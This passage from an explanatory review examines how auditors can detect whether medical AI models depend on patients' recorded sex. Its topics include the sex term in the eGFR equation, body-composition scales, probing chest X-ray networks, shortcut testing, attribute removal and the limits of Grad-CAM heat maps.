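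Another experiment corrected the original model so that its average outputs for women and men were nearly equal. The corrected model used sex and relationship to offset the effect of marital status. Removing a difference between groups can therefore require a model to use sex, and the difference can remain if the sex field is hidden.

The total measures only differences between averages. For the model that alerts for older men and younger women, every fairness Shapley value would be zero, but Adler and colleagues' method would change many of its predictions.

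### When sex is already in the number

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The result, eGFR, is an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, published by the US government's kidney research institute, gives the 2021 CKD-EPI equation:

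eGFR = 142 × min(*C*/κ, 1)^α × max(*C*/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

*C* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). For women, κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241. For men, κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302. Take a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1. This is above κ for either sex, so the factor with α equals 1 and drops out:

- Recorded as male: 142 × (1.1/0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^60 = 76.9
- Recorded as female: 142 × (1.1/0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^60 × 1.012 = 57.5

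Clinicians commonly treat a value below 60 as a sign of reduced kidney function, so the same blood sample can be above or below the threshold depending on the patient's recorded sex. At age 60, this happens for any creatinine between about 1.07 and 1.35.

| Creatinine at age 60 (mg/dL) | eGFR if recorded as male | eGFR if recorded as female |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 111 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 98 | 73 |
| 1.1 | 77 | 58 |
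| 1.3 | 63 | 47 |

Suppose a model with no sex field predicts a 20% risk of drug toxicity for patients with an eGFR below 60 and 10% for everyone else. The 60-year-old's recorded sex determines which risk the clinician sees, but feature attribution assigns the entire effect to kidney function. This is correct for the model alone, because the laboratory applied the sex correction before the model ran.

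Tests for proxies can miss this dependence too. The equation corrects for men having more muscle on average, and therefore more creatinine. If the correction worked perfectly and true kidney function had the same distribution in both sexes, eGFR would not be associated with sex. Datta and colleagues' association score and the fairness Shapley value for eGFR would both be zero, and Adler and colleagues' method would leave eGFR unaltered. Yet changing the recorded sex from male to female would still lower the eGFR of anyone with a creatinine above 0.9 by 25%. Raw creatinine, which is not adjusted for sex, would look like the proxy instead.

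The auditor has to treat the laboratory's equation as part of the model to detect the dependence. The combined program takes creatinine, age and recorded sex as inputs, and changing recorded sex changes the predicted risk from 10% to 20%. Shapley values calculated on those three inputs would also attribute part of the prediction to sex.

The size of the effect depends on which equation the laboratory chose. NIDDK also lists one that uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and one that combines it with creatinine. For a patient with a creatinine above 0.9, changing the recorded sex from male to female lowers the combined estimate by 16% and the estimate from cystatin C alone by 7%. An auditor therefore needs to know the equation's name and version.

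Developers may not notice that an input is derived partly from sex. Tripathi and colleagues found that their surgical data included ideal body weight, which depends only on sex and height. A model that receives both height and ideal body weight can recover the recorded sex exactly, even after developers delete the sex field. The team identified this input by predicting sex from the other inputs with a logistic regression, which is simple enough to show which inputs contributed most. The same check might miss a sex correction that removes an input's association with sex, as the one in the kidney equation could.

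The sex-specific reference ranges mentioned earlier can also reveal a patient's recorded sex. If a laboratory flags haemoglobin as low when it is below 130 grams per litre in men and below 120 in women, a result of 125 is low for a patient recorded as male and normal for one recorded as female. A model that receives both the flag and the number can infer the recorded sex of any patient whose result is between 120 and 130.

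### Body-composition devices

Some bathroom scales estimate body fat by passing a small electric current through the body and measuring the resistance. An equation converts the resistance into an estimate of the mass of everything except fat. *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (Albert and Delano, 2021) gives a published example of such an equation, which adds 4.229 kg to the estimate for men. For a person weighing 70 kg, that lowers estimated body fat by 6 percentage points.

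Albert and Delano tested a scale made by Withings. It asked for a "gender" and offered pictures of a person in a skirt and a person in trousers. When Delano changed Albert's profile from the skirt to the trousers, the estimate of Albert's body fat dropped by 10 percentage points. That is more than the published equation would produce for an adult of ordinary weight, so the scale probably uses a different correction, but Withings doesn't publish its equations.

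Changing the profile revealed the dependence without any knowledge of the equation. But the test couldn't show which reading was more accurate, or which people the manufacturer had used to fit its equations. If a clinic copied such a reading into a patient's record, a model would receive a number labelled "body fat", and the model's developers might never learn that the number had been affected by a choice between two pictures.

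### What the auditor needs to know

To look for proxies, an auditor needs the model's inputs and outputs and the recorded sex of each test patient, even when the model doesn't receive sex as an input. If a developer deletes sex from the whole dataset to prevent bias, the auditor can't do this check. Access to the model's internals helps the auditor locate the calculation that acts as a proxy, as in Datta and colleagues' method.

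For every calculated input, the auditor needs the formula, the raw measurements and the sex entry that the laboratory or device used. That entry may differ from the one now in the record if somebody has since changed it. The auditor can sometimes work out which sex was used from the other values. If a 60-year-old's record contains a creatinine of 1.1 and an eGFR of 77 from the 2021 equation, the laboratory must have calculated the estimate for a male patient. If the record contains only the eGFR, the auditor can't determine which sex the laboratory used, even with complete access to the model.

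### When a proxy is legitimate physiology

After a proxy is found, someone still has to decide whether the model should use it. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person or institution that rules on each case. In one version of Begley and colleagues' method, users make a similar judgement by naming "resolving variables", characteristics they consider fair grounds for different treatment. The method then counts only the differences that remain between people who share those characteristics. For example, if doctors accept diabetes as a reason for a higher predicted risk of kidney disease, the method doesn't count a difference between the sexes that arises only because more men have diabetes.

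To test whether an input carries medical information beyond sex, researchers can check whether it predicts the disease within a single sex. McCabe and colleagues did this for knee osteoarthritis, with separate models for 1,442 women and 1,250 men. Among women, a history of hysterectomy can't serve as a proxy for being female, because everyone in the sample is recorded as female. It might still help predict osteoarthritis, since hysterectomy, pregnancy and hormone treatment can alter hormone levels, which may affect cartilage. The selection procedure retained some of the sex-specific inputs, but accuracy hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for women's AUROC was 0.731 to 0.803 with the separate model and 0.728 to 0.799 with the general one. The case for including these inputs therefore rests more on biology than on demonstrated improvement in prediction.

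An input that passes this test can still affect predictions in two ways in a model fitted to both sexes. Hysterectomy might raise a woman's predicted risk of osteoarthritis partly because of her hormones and partly because, without a sex field, it is the model's only indicator that she belongs to the sex with higher rates of the disease. Including a sex field could separate the two effects, so removing it for fairness can make a legitimate input harder to interpret.

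The sex correction in the kidney equation also has a physiological basis. But like "F" as a proxy for oestrogen, it can be wrong for individuals, such as a woman with unusually large muscles or a man who has lost muscle through illness. NIDDK recommends using creatinine and cystatin C together, especially when the estimate is close to a value that would change a decision, as it is for the 60-year-old.

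Albert and Delano consider removing sex from the equation used by body-composition scales, but acknowledge that this would make readings less accurate on average. They would prefer manufacturers to measure what sex stands in for, such as body shape or hormone status, though researchers don't yet know enough about which measurements would work. Until then, they advise people who must choose one of two options to pick the one that best matches their hormone levels, which may affect body composition more than other sex characteristics do.

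## Does an image model that can identify sex use it to diagnose?

Radiologists can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and so can neural networks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. A simple classifier could predict sex from CheXzero's internal representation with an AUROC of 0.92. The share of disease CheXzero missed also differed more between groups of patients than the share three radiologists missed, and the researchers suggested that the encoded demographic information might explain this. Their explanation assumes that CheXzero's disease scores depend on the sex it encodes, but a network can encode sex without using it to diagnose.

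### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a network's internal representation. In a typical disease model, many layers turn the X-ray into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for the disease. DenseNet-121, a common choice for X-rays, has 1,024 of these features. To probe it for sex, the auditor freezes every layer up to the features, discards the last layer and trains a new one to predict recorded sex from the features. The auditor then measures the new layer's AUROC on patients it was not trained on.

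If a disease is more common in one sex, a probe for sex will have an AUROC above 0.5 even on a model that detects only the disease. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a perfect diagnosis alone predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference in prevalence between the sexes. If 40% of men and 30% of women have the disease, the AUROC is 0.55. Probes for sex on chest X-rays often score above 0.9, so they must pick up much more than the diagnosis.

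### Colours and shapes

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain with coloured shapes why a successful probe doesn't prove use. Suppose a network has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its task is to separate blue objects from orange ones. Each object is also either a cross or a circle. There are three scenarios:

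- **A.** Colour depends only on *x*₁ and shape only on *x*₂. The network needs only *x*₁ for its task, and a probe for shape that receives *x*₁ fails.
- **B.** Colour and shape both depend on both features, but in different combinations. For example, an object might be blue if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive and a cross if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive. The network calculates only the sum, which reveals nothing about shape if the objects are spread evenly. A probe can calculate the difference from the same two features and identify every shape.
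- **C.** Colour and shape go together, so that most blue objects are crosses. The weights that separate the colours also separate the shapes, and the network may be using one to predict the other.

In the clinical case, disease takes the place of colour and sex takes the place of shape. A failed probe indicates scenario A, in which the model can't be using sex. If the probe succeeds, the model could be in B or C, and even a perfect score can't distinguish them because the probe also scores perfectly in B. Success is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses sex. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity.

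A probe can also fail because it is too simple. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) applied three kinds of probe to several X-ray models. All three predicted sex better than chance, but in some models a small neural network detected race and the simpler probes barely did. A probe's simplicity matters less when the disease model's last layer is equally simple, because if that layer's weights separated women from men, the probe could learn the same weights.

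### What the probes found in X-ray models

Glocker and colleagues used two US collections, CheXpert (127,118 scans of 42,884 patients) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans of 43,209 patients). They trained DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions and then probed it for sex. The probe's AUROC on CheXpert was above 0.90.

For comparison, they probed three other networks: one trained to detect disease from men's X-rays only, one trained to classify everyday photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and one with random weights and no training. The first two also scored above 0.90 for sex, and the untrained network scored well above chance. The ImageNet network had no X-rays in its training data, so it can't have learned to recognise a patient's sex as a way of predicting disease. A high score from a disease model is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to that model, since almost any network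 that processes the image will preserve the visible differences between women and men.

To test more directly whether a model uses sex to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues trained a multitask model, a single network with separate last layers for disease, sex and race. If knowing a patient's sex helped to detect disease, training on both should improve disease detection. For the two labels they examined, it made little difference, with AUROC staying within about 0.01 of the ordinary disease model's. One objection is that the ordinary model may already have identified sex so well that the extra training added nothing. Glocker and colleagues reply that a probe on the ordinary model should then predict sex about as well as the multitask model does, but its AUROC was about 0.07 lower. This reply is only partly convincing, because the difference shows that the ordinary model encodes sex less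 strongly than it could, and a model can still use information that it encodes imperfectly.

They also inspected the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. In the ordinary disease model, the first direction separated healthy patients from ill ones, and women and men overlapped along it. Women and men did not differ significantly along any of the first four directions or in the two disease scores. In the multitask model, the first direction corresponded to sex and the second to disease. These directions are at right angles by construction, so the pattern resembles scenario B. But the multitask model's disease scores did differ significantly between women and men, which suggests that sex and disease were not completely separated. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that their inspection could miss weak associations.

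Subgroup gaps in the same models were hard to interpret because they depended on who was in the test set. With one cut-off for everyone, the MIMIC-CXR model wrongly reported pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 18% of women's scans without it and 22% of men's. Glocker and colleagues then kept the models the same but resampled the test set so that racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The rates became 19% and 21%, which halved the difference. On CheXpert, resampling introduced a gap. The model recognised 79% of normal scans in both sexes before resampling, but 78% for women and 82% for men afterwards.

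The same inspection gave a more worrying result in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), which examined a foundation model, a network trained on a large body of data so that others can reuse its features for their own tasks. This one was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Women and men differed significantly in all four main directions, including those that mostly captured disease. Disease models built on its features were also 6.8% to 7.8% worse at recognising normal scans in women than their average across groups. This looks more like scenario C, but it doesn't establish that sex caused the errors. Differences in anatomy, for example, could both change the features and make the task harder in women.

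### Shortcut testing

Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a more direct way to test whether the attribute matters. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this for age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. A shortcut usually means a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Because age can be a real risk factor, they instead defined a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

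Their test adds a second output layer, which predicts age, to a disease model. During training, corrections from both output layers pass back through the network they share. The researchers multiply the corrections from the age layer by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and a negative number reverses the corrections so that the features encode it less. They trained 125 models to detect pleural effusion, using 25 multipliers with five random starting points for each.

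The researchers trained a probe to predict age from each model's features. Using the ordinary disease model's features gave an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The researchers also measured unfairness, defined as how much the rates of detected cases and false alarms changed with age. If the models were using age as a shortcut, a larger probe error (weaker encoding) should go with less unfairness, giving a negative correlation.

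| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between probe error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced by age | About none | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test therefore detected a shortcut where the researchers had introduced one and found none where they had removed the age difference. Measuring only how strongly the models encoded age would not have distinguished these cases. Among models whose probes had similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance varied with age by an average of 1.6% per decade after training on balanced data and 47% per decade after training on biased data.

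The test can also indicate that a gap has another cause. In the data for a model of skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's features strongly encoded age, and it detected acne much less often in older patients. But the correlation was −0.177 and not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the gap. This conclusion is less certain than the biased and balanced X-ray results, because −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

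Brown and colleagues tested race, but not sex, in a model that detects enlarged hearts. They measured encoding by the probe's AUROC, which rises as encoding gets stronger, and found a correlation of 0.469 between encoding and unfairness. Some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and equally accurate. The same procedure should work for recorded sex, which also has two values in these datasets.

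The main obstacle for an outside auditor is that the test requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model many times. The result also describes the training procedure rather than the particular model a hospital uses, which is only one product of that procedure. The test doesn't measure how large the shortcut is, and it would miss a use of sex that affected women's and men's error rates equally.

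### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a relation between encoding and unfairness on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, training method and settings, and compared how well a probe predicted an attribute from each model with the gap in the model's error rates between groups. The errors they counted were ill patients called healthy when the task was to identify normal scans, and missed cases when it was to detect a disease.

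Models that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that recognise normal scans and 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion. Only one of the paper's five highlighted correlations was for sex alone, at 0.59 in models that detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). That correlation means differences in encoding account for about a third of the variation in the gap.

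Yang and colleagues also tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. The gaps there were smaller when they chose the models that encoded an attribute least than when they chose the models with the smallest gaps on the original data. They conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it for prediction. The correlation between encoding and gaps is consistent with shortcuts but can't prove that the models use them, because a training setting could separately strengthen the encoding and widen the gap.

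### Removing an attribute

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how removing an attribute affects diagnosis. They used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients and ten labels, such as effusion and pneumonia, taken from radiologists' reports. Of their six image models, four were trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays. The 24 attributes included sex, age and race, as well as many other illnesses. They kept the image models frozen and trained only a simple final classifier to predict each label.

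To remove sex from the features, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts each feature from the patient's sex, and subtracted the predicted values. This amounts to subtracting the average for the patient's sex from each feature. They then trained a new classifier on the altered features and measured how far its AUROC fell.

| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Average fall in AUROC after removal | Typical odds ratio with the labels |
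|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 | 1.1 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 1.3 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 1.4 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 1.5 |
| Depression | 0.588 | Under 0.001 | 1.1 |

The features encoded sex more strongly than any other attribute, yet removing it barely reduced diagnostic performance. Removing heart failure reduced performance at least 18 times as much. The odds ratios in the last column help explain the difference. An odds ratio compares the odds of a label, such as effusion, in patients with and without the attribute, and 1 means no association. (The typical values here treat positive and negative associations alike.) Heart failure often causes fluid in and around the lungs, while sex has little association with most of the ten labels. Across all combinations of model, attribute and label, the odds ratio explained about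 half the variation in how much removal reduced performance. Encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point.

Average AUROC differed by 0.069 between the racial groups on which the model performed best and worst, many times more than it fell when race was removed. Removing race also left this gap almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in CheXzero, where removing race lowered AUROC by 0.0013 and the gap was 0.059. They think the gaps reflect differences between groups in how common the conditions are and how they appear on the images, as well as chance variation in small groups.

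All the main results come from one Boston hospital, with many patients from intensive care and the emergency department. A smaller check on CheXpert gave similar results for race, but the researchers couldn't test the other illnesses there because CheXpert has no linked diagnoses. They also removed only linearly encoded information. A small neural network could still predict sex from the altered features with an AUROC of 0.97, so a more complex disease classifier might still have been able to use it. The researchers partly addressed this by applying a nonlinear method to five attributes. Sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of heart failure, but not zero. The models were frozen, whereas developers often continue training the whole network for a particular disease, which could make it depend more on sex.

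Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so a small loss also doesn't show that the original classifier ignored the attribute. Like permutation importance, their measure can miss a use of sex that changes patients' scores but barely affects AUROC.

### How both findings can hold

Both patterns can be true because Yang and colleagues compared models on a single attribute, while Kim and colleagues compared attributes within the same models. Among models that detect pneumothorax, those that encode sex more strongly may have larger gaps between the sexes. Within each of those models, sex may still contribute less to the diagnosis than heart failure does.

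The two teams also measured different outcomes. Suppose a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well in each sex, but gives every man a slightly higher score than a woman with the same signs. With one cut-off for everyone, men get more false alarms and women more missed cases. Yang and colleagues would record this gap in error rates, but Kim and colleagues could find almost no effect, because AUROC would be the same for men and women and might hardly change overall.

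Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, provide evidence that this difference matters, at least for age. They used LEACE, a method that removes differences in average features between groups, to erase sex, race and age together from the features of frozen image models. They then measured how often ill patients in CheXpert were called healthy. With BiomedCLIP's features, the rate of this error was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before the erasure, and 5.4 points higher after it. Overall AUROC fell by only about 0.02. With RAD-DINO's features, the gap in error rates shrank only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Kim and colleagues removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation and found no consistent change in the AUROC gaps between age groups or sexes.

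Askari and Golnari's results for sex give little support to the idea that encoding leads to unfairness. RAD-DINO's features encoded sex almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00 after rounding), but the gap between women and men was close to zero before and after the erasure. Because there was hardly any gap to reduce, and a small neural network could still predict sex after the erasure with an AUROC of 0.994, the experiment can't show whether the disease classifier used sex in some way that left the error rates equal.

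Askari and Golnari mainly studied exposure, the risk that someone could work out whether a patient's X-rays were in the training data. They trained 200 classifiers at a time, each on a random half of the patients, and tested whether patients whose sex, race or age was easiest to predict were also easiest to identify as training patients. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the association was close enough to zero to count as none. Erasing the attributes didn't reduce the risk either. Exposure depended more on how large the classifier was, how long it trained and how unusual the patient was. Removing sex to make a model fairer therefore may not also protect patients' privacy.

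### When removal itself misleads

Removing sex is harder to interpret when the disease is more common in one sex. Take a hypothetical feature that equals 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. It contains no information about sex except what the diagnosis reveals. There are equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women are ill, so the feature's average is 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. Kim and colleagues' method would subtract those averages:

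| Patients | Feature before removal | Feature after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ill men | 1 | 0.4 |
| Healthy men | 0 | −0.6 |
| Ill women | 1 | 0.8 |
| Healthy women | 0 | −0.2 |

The feature's average is now zero for both sexes, so a linear probe trained on all patients can't detect sex from it. But among ill patients, every man has a value of 0.4 and every woman has 0.8. The subtraction has added information about sex to a feature that previously held no more than the diagnosis itself provides.

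Removing sex has also made diagnosis harder. The difference between ill men and healthy women has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, and these pairs make up half of all possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. If the feature were noisier, AUROC would fall, even though the original feature never used sex. A fall in accuracy after removing an attribute therefore does not prove that the model used it. This may explain some of the loss when Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, and they caution that the loss could reflect other image features associated with the attribute. The effect should be small for sex in their data, because sex was only weakly associated with the labels.

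He et al. proved a general version of this conflict. If the diagnosis and the attribute are associated, a representation that keeps any linear information about the diagnosis cannot hide the attribute from linear probes both in the whole population and among patients with the same diagnosis. They showed this on chest X-rays, with pneumothorax as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the attribute. After they applied LEACE, a probe for chest tubes across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but other probes could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

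Their solution is to remove only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. In the hypothetical example, there are no such differences, so the method would leave the feature alone and correctly show no loss. In the X-ray experiment, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. An auditor could apply the same method to sex, but would need the sex and diagnosis of each patient used to fit it.

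Developers who remove sex information as a remedy can force the model to make errors. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) consider a representation with the same distribution in every group, so that no probe can predict the group. A model that receives only this representation must flag the same share of women and men. If 30% of men and 10% of women have the disease, the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are.

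They found the same conflict in experiments. In Dutch census records, one method reduced the probe's AUROC for group membership from 0.77 to 0.52, but the model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the gap in error rates between groups grew from 0.05 to 0.31. They also found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and suspect that this failure explains the benefits reported in earlier studies. The same explanation could apply to Yang and colleagues' results at other hospitals, where the smallest gaps came from a method that tries to remove group information during training.

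When Parikh and colleagues matched the distributions only among people with the same outcome, the census model kept an AUROC of 0.89 and the gap in error rates was 0.03. In medicine, this version also causes a problem if ill women in the training data tend to have milder disease than ill men, because matching their representations makes the same internal value stand for mild disease in a woman and more severe disease in a man.

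## Can heat maps and altered images reveal reliance on sex?

A heat map is easier for a clinician to read than the results of probes and removal experiments, which work with a network's internal numbers. It colours the regions of an image that an attribution method identifies as contributing to a prediction, so a reader can see, for example, whether a pneumonia score came from the lungs or from a text label in the corner. Reliance on sex is harder to see, because some of the tissue that differs between women and men lies in front of the organs where disease appears.

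### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, a widely used method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), starts from the last layer that retains information about position. In DenseNet-121, this layer produces 1,024 small grids called feature maps, each for a different pattern the network has learned. Each cell in a map records how strongly that pattern appears in one part of the image. For an image 224 pixels wide, each map has 7 × 7 cells. If the X-ray is 35 cm across, each cell is 5 cm across.

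Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the value of feature map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and let *y* be the model's score for a disease.

1. For every cell of feature map *k*, calculate the gradient of *y*, which is how fast the score rises as the cell's value rises. The average of these gradients is the map's weight, *α*ₖ.
2. In each cell, add up the weighted values of all the feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).
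3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

A heat map shows where a model found evidence but not what the evidence was, because the second step adds the feature maps together. Suppose one feature map responds to fluid around the lungs and another to breast tissue. In an X-ray of a woman with pleural effusion, both have a value of 0.8 in the cell over the bottom of the right lung and 0 everywhere else. One disease model gives fluid a weight of 1 and breast tissue a weight of 0, and a second model does the reverse. Both models produce identical heat maps, with a heat of 0.8 in that cell, although only the first detects the disease. An X-ray of a man with the same fluid and no visible breast tissue would reveal the difference, because the second model would give him a much lower score than the first.

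*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) presents the same ambiguity in a network trained to predict sex itself. The network reached an AUROC of 0.96 on patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, and 1.00 after rounding on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The researchers expected it to rely on breast tissue. Its Grad-CAM maps covered that tissue but also the shoulder blades, more so in a female patient than in a male one. The maps don't show whether the network responded to the size of those bones, the muscle around them or the position of the arms.

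To find out whether diagnostic models would use sex, Jabbour and colleagues skewed the training data so that every patient with the diagnosis had one recorded sex and every patient without it had the other. They then tested the models on patients in whom sex and diagnosis were unrelated.

| Data | Diagnosis | AUROC, unskewed training | AUROC, skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
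| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The loss of accuracy is strong evidence that the models had learned to use sex, and the researchers found it by comparing outputs, without heat maps. They also scored the heart-failure predictions as if they were predictions of sex. When sex and diagnosis are unrelated, a high AUROC on this measure indicates that the model depends on sex or something associated with it. An outsider could run this check with only the model's outputs and the patients' recorded sex.

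### Do plausible maps go with correct answers?

Some users trust a prediction when its heat map highlights the right organ. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with 303,768 yes-or-no decisions from each of two networks, at the US hospital that supplied the training data and at sites in California and Hanoi. For 57.5% of findings in a benchmark set, the hottest point of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time.

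The researchers then scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, and checked whether this score distinguished the network's true positives from its false positives. At the training hospital, the map score did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 for DenseNet-121. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's output and its cut-off, reached 0.65. In Hanoi, the map score rose to 0.62, but confidence reached 0.69. Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011.

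DenseNet-121 computes a weighted total for each cell in a grid over the image, then averages the totals and adds a constant to get its disease score. Before negative values are set to zero, the heat map shows these same totals, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the new maps were almost uncorrelated with the old, which shows that the maps do depend on what the network has learned. They did not study sex, but they would have counted a map highlighting breast tissue in front of the lungs as concentrated on the chest.

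### Tests with planted biases

Researchers can test an explanation more strictly by planting a bias in a model and checking whether the explanation exposes it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The hand X-ray models sorted images by bone age, and the researchers marked every image in the pre-puberty group with a hospital's tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as biased only if adding the planted signal to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to "pre-puberty".

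The researchers tested four gradient-based attribution methods. When an X-ray contained the tag, the biased model's heat maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily have wrongly concluded that this model relied on the tag too. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

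A user who doesn't suspect a tag may only inspect X-rays without one. On these images, the similarity between the biased and normal models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal the user doesn't suspect. But on their scale, values below 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. To see this difference, a user would still need a normal model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't identify the tag as the cause.

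They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a biased classifier was 4. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had both a warning and a concept-based method, which tests a model's sensitivity to a pattern the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some may be effective even for unsuspected signals.

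An auditor looking for dependence on sex is between these situations. The auditor already suspects sex, but can't add it to an X-ray like a tag and may not know which pixels carry it. A visible shortcut is much easier to check. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) studied chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Two data science students labelled the X-rays that showed a drain. With those labels, a comparison was enough to find the problem in a model trained to detect collapsed lungs, which reached an AUROC of 0.85 when all the test patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.77 when none did.

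### Brightness, blur and sex

Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, planted a sex imbalance as well as visible changes. They presented the work at a workshop on gender bias in language processing. Their explanations are lists of weighted words instead of heat maps. The method relies on networks that represent images and words in the same numerical space. They used CLIP, trained on general images and captions, and UniMedCLIP, trained on medical ones.

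The researchers began with 1,000 CheXpert X-rays and balanced the sexes between patients with and without an enlarged heart. They fitted a logistic regression to detect the condition from the networks' image features, then approximated its coefficients with a weighted sum of word representations. A positive weight for "globular", for example, means that the classifier associates an enlarged heart with whatever the network associates with that word.

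In the first experiment, the researchers brightened or blurred the images of one diagnostic group. CLIP's explanation gave more weight to "blurred" after the blurring. UniMedCLIP's explanation hardly changed, and its weight for "blurred" was not statistically significant. Both explanations responded to brightness, CLIP's through the word "dark" and UniMedCLIP's through "bright".

In the second, they raised the number of men with an enlarged heart and reduced the number of healthy men, by 5%, 15% or 25%. As the imbalance grew, the weight for "male" should have risen and that for "female" fallen. Neither changed much, and "female" had the higher weight in both networks, the opposite of the planted association.

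Bertolini and colleagues think the method failed because the networks' representations of the words "male" and "female" don't match the signs of sex in an X-ray. When they retrieved the 100 images that best represented each word, the words matched the patients' recorded sex poorly. Both networks also rated most X-rays as closer to "male" than to "female". On an X-ray of a woman, CLIP's attention maps for the two words were nearly the same.

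Another possibility is that Bertolini and colleagues' classifiers had learned to use sex only weakly or not at all. Bertolini and colleagues did not confirm that the classifiers depended on sex, whereas Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their biased models depended on the planted signal before testing the explanations. Even the largest imbalance Bertolini and colleagues tested was mild compared with the complete separation in Jabbour and colleagues' skewed data. The experiment still shows that an auditor shouldn't treat a low weight for "male" or "female" as evidence that a model ignores sex.

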